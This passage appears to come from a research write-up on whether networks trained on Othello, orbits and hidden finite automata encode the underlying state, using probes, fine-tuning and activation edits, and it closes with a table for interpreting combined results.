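| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
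| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba, untrained | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Mamba, trained | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

All the trained networks made legal moves every time on the line and about 90 percent of the time in Othello. On the line, training improved both measures for the two recurrent networks but only one for the transformer. In Othello, training did not help the transformer respect the state, and it made all three networks worse at distinguishing states.

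The networks tended to treat different Othello boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This does not prove that the activations lacked the rest of the board. A recurrent network must store at least some of those other squares to predict later moves. Fine-tuning on a small dataset probably picks up whatever information is easiest to use, and next-move training makes the legal moves easy to use.

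In the orbit experiment, a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that described its output. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. For a comparison model that received the true masses and positions, it produced Newton's law every time.

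That comparison model had an unfair advantage. The force depends on the planet's mass, but a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a heavy star, so the transformer may have been unable to infer the mass from the positions. This doesn't explain the whole failure, because the force should fall with the square of the distance whatever the masses, and three of the five formulas did not contain the distance. The model may also have stored the orbit as an ellipse, as the long-window models in *From Kepler to Newton* did, which would make forces harder to learn from a few examples. The test therefore measures whether the model can readily use a state for a particular new task, which is a narrower question than whether it has the state.

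### Reward and state in hidden automata

Allchin designed an experiment to distinguish agents that fail to encode a state from agents that fail to act on it. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that moves between them according to the symbols it receives. At each step, there is a 0.5 probability that the agent chooses the symbol; otherwise, the environment picks one at random. The agent observes the symbols but never the state. It receives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

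Since the automaton is known, a program can calculate the best possible result exactly. Let $V(q,r)$ be the chance of success from state $q$ with $r$ steps left, $\delta(q,a)$ the state that follows $q$ after symbol $a$, and $c$ the probability that the agent chooses. Then

$$V(q,r) = c\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1) + (1-c)\,\text{average}_a\, V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1),$$

where $V(q,0)$ is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. Suppose the agent has to end with an even number of ones. If it controls the last symbol, it can always succeed, and if not, its chance is one half. The best possible success rate is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 67 percent of the optimum.

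Allchin measured three things for each task: the agent's reward as a share of this optimum, how well a linear probe recovered the state, and how accurately a network of the same kind could output the state when trained directly to do so. The third measurement shows whether the network could represent the state at all. The agents were small recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning, so they had to carry any information about the past in a vector of 128 numbers.

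The main test used 153 new random automata with three to seven states, and five training runs on each. In 103 of them, no symbol sends two states to the same next state. These are called *permutation automata*. One example is tracking whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. The agent can never forget the past in such a task, because every earlier symbol still affects the current state. In the other 50 automata, some symbols merge states, which can make old information irrelevant.

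The directly trained networks learned to output the state almost perfectly. Yet for 86 of the 103 permutation automata, the agents' average probe recovery was below 0.5, compared with 20 of the 50 others. Counting all 153 automata by reward as well gives this picture:

| Reward | State recovered | State not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| At least 85% of the optimum | 26 | 2 |
| Less than 85% | 21 | 104 |

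The probe recovered the state in 26 of 28 high-reward cases, so high reward was good evidence here that the agent had encoded it. Low reward was weaker evidence that the agent had not, because it had encoded the state in 21 of 125 low-reward cases.

Two further tasks illustrate the difference. In one, the agent had to end a sequence with 1000. The probe scored 62 percentage points above the majority-class baseline, but the agent earned only 41 percent of the optimal reward. In the other, the agent had to produce a valid barcode checksum, which requires 20 states. The probe scored only 3 points above the baseline, and the agent earned 18 percent of the optimal reward. Rewards alone would not show that the first agent needs better control and the second needs training that teaches it the state.

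Allchin's explanation for the permutation automata is that reward gives the agent little information about its early actions. In the even-or-odd task, one random symbol later in the sequence makes both outcomes equally likely, whatever the agent did before. An early action affects the reward only if the agent controls every later step. With $s$ steps left, the probability of this is $0.5^s$, or about 0.1 percent for ten steps. This calculation assumes the agent's later actions don't yet depend on the symbols it observes, as at the start of training.

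An intervention on the task supports this explanation. On a counter with five states, agents earned 50 percent of the optimal reward, and the probe scored 17 points above the majority class. Allchin then added a signal that revealed the state at one step in ten and was noise otherwise. Reward rose to 90 percent of the optimum and the probe's margin to 38 points. Training the agent to also predict the signal raised reward to 93 percent and the margin to 47 points.

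The classification is fairly robust. A nonlinear probe agreed on 103 of the 106 automata where the linear probe had failed, and moving the recovery threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 did not change the pattern. But the 86 of 103 is not an estimate for everyday tasks, because Allchin deliberately included many hard permutation automata, which are rare among random ones. All seven automata extracted from real business records were of the merging kind and learnable. The result also depends on the training method. With a weaker method, agents learned a three-state counter when given five times as much training, but the extra training made no difference on the even-or-odd task.

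Agents did not always use a state that could be read from their activations. On a task where agents encoded the state but performed poorly, Allchin edited the activations towards a different state. Across five training runs, the agent switched to the correct action for the new state in 4 to 47 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 7 percent for random edits. Two of the five runs did no better than random.

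### Combining the results

The table gives the most reasonable interpretation of each combination, assuming the behavioural test used the reference scores described earlier and the probe beat its controls.

| Behaviour with input withheld | Probe reads the state | Editing it has the predicted effect | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | Yes, including at later steps | The model stores the state, uses it and carries its effects forward |
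| Good | Yes | No | The model stores the state but may use another copy or another method |
| Good | No | Not tested | The state has an unexpected form, or the task doesn't require it |
| Good on average, but equivalent histories give different continuations | Yes | Not tested | The stored state doesn't fully control the predictions |
| Poor | Yes | Yes | The model uses the state but advances it badly or chooses poor actions |
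| Poor | Yes | No | The model may store information that it doesn't use |
| Poor | No, but a directly trained network can represent it | Not tested | Training did not teach the state |
| Poor | No, and a directly trained network fails too | Not tested | The network may be unable to represent the state, or the observations may not determine it |

The rows with a failed probe or edit are the least certain, because the tester may have looked in the wrong layer or changed too few tokens. Before concluding that a state is missing, the tester should probe all layers together, try a nonlinear probe, and confirm that the same method finds the state in a network trained to output it.
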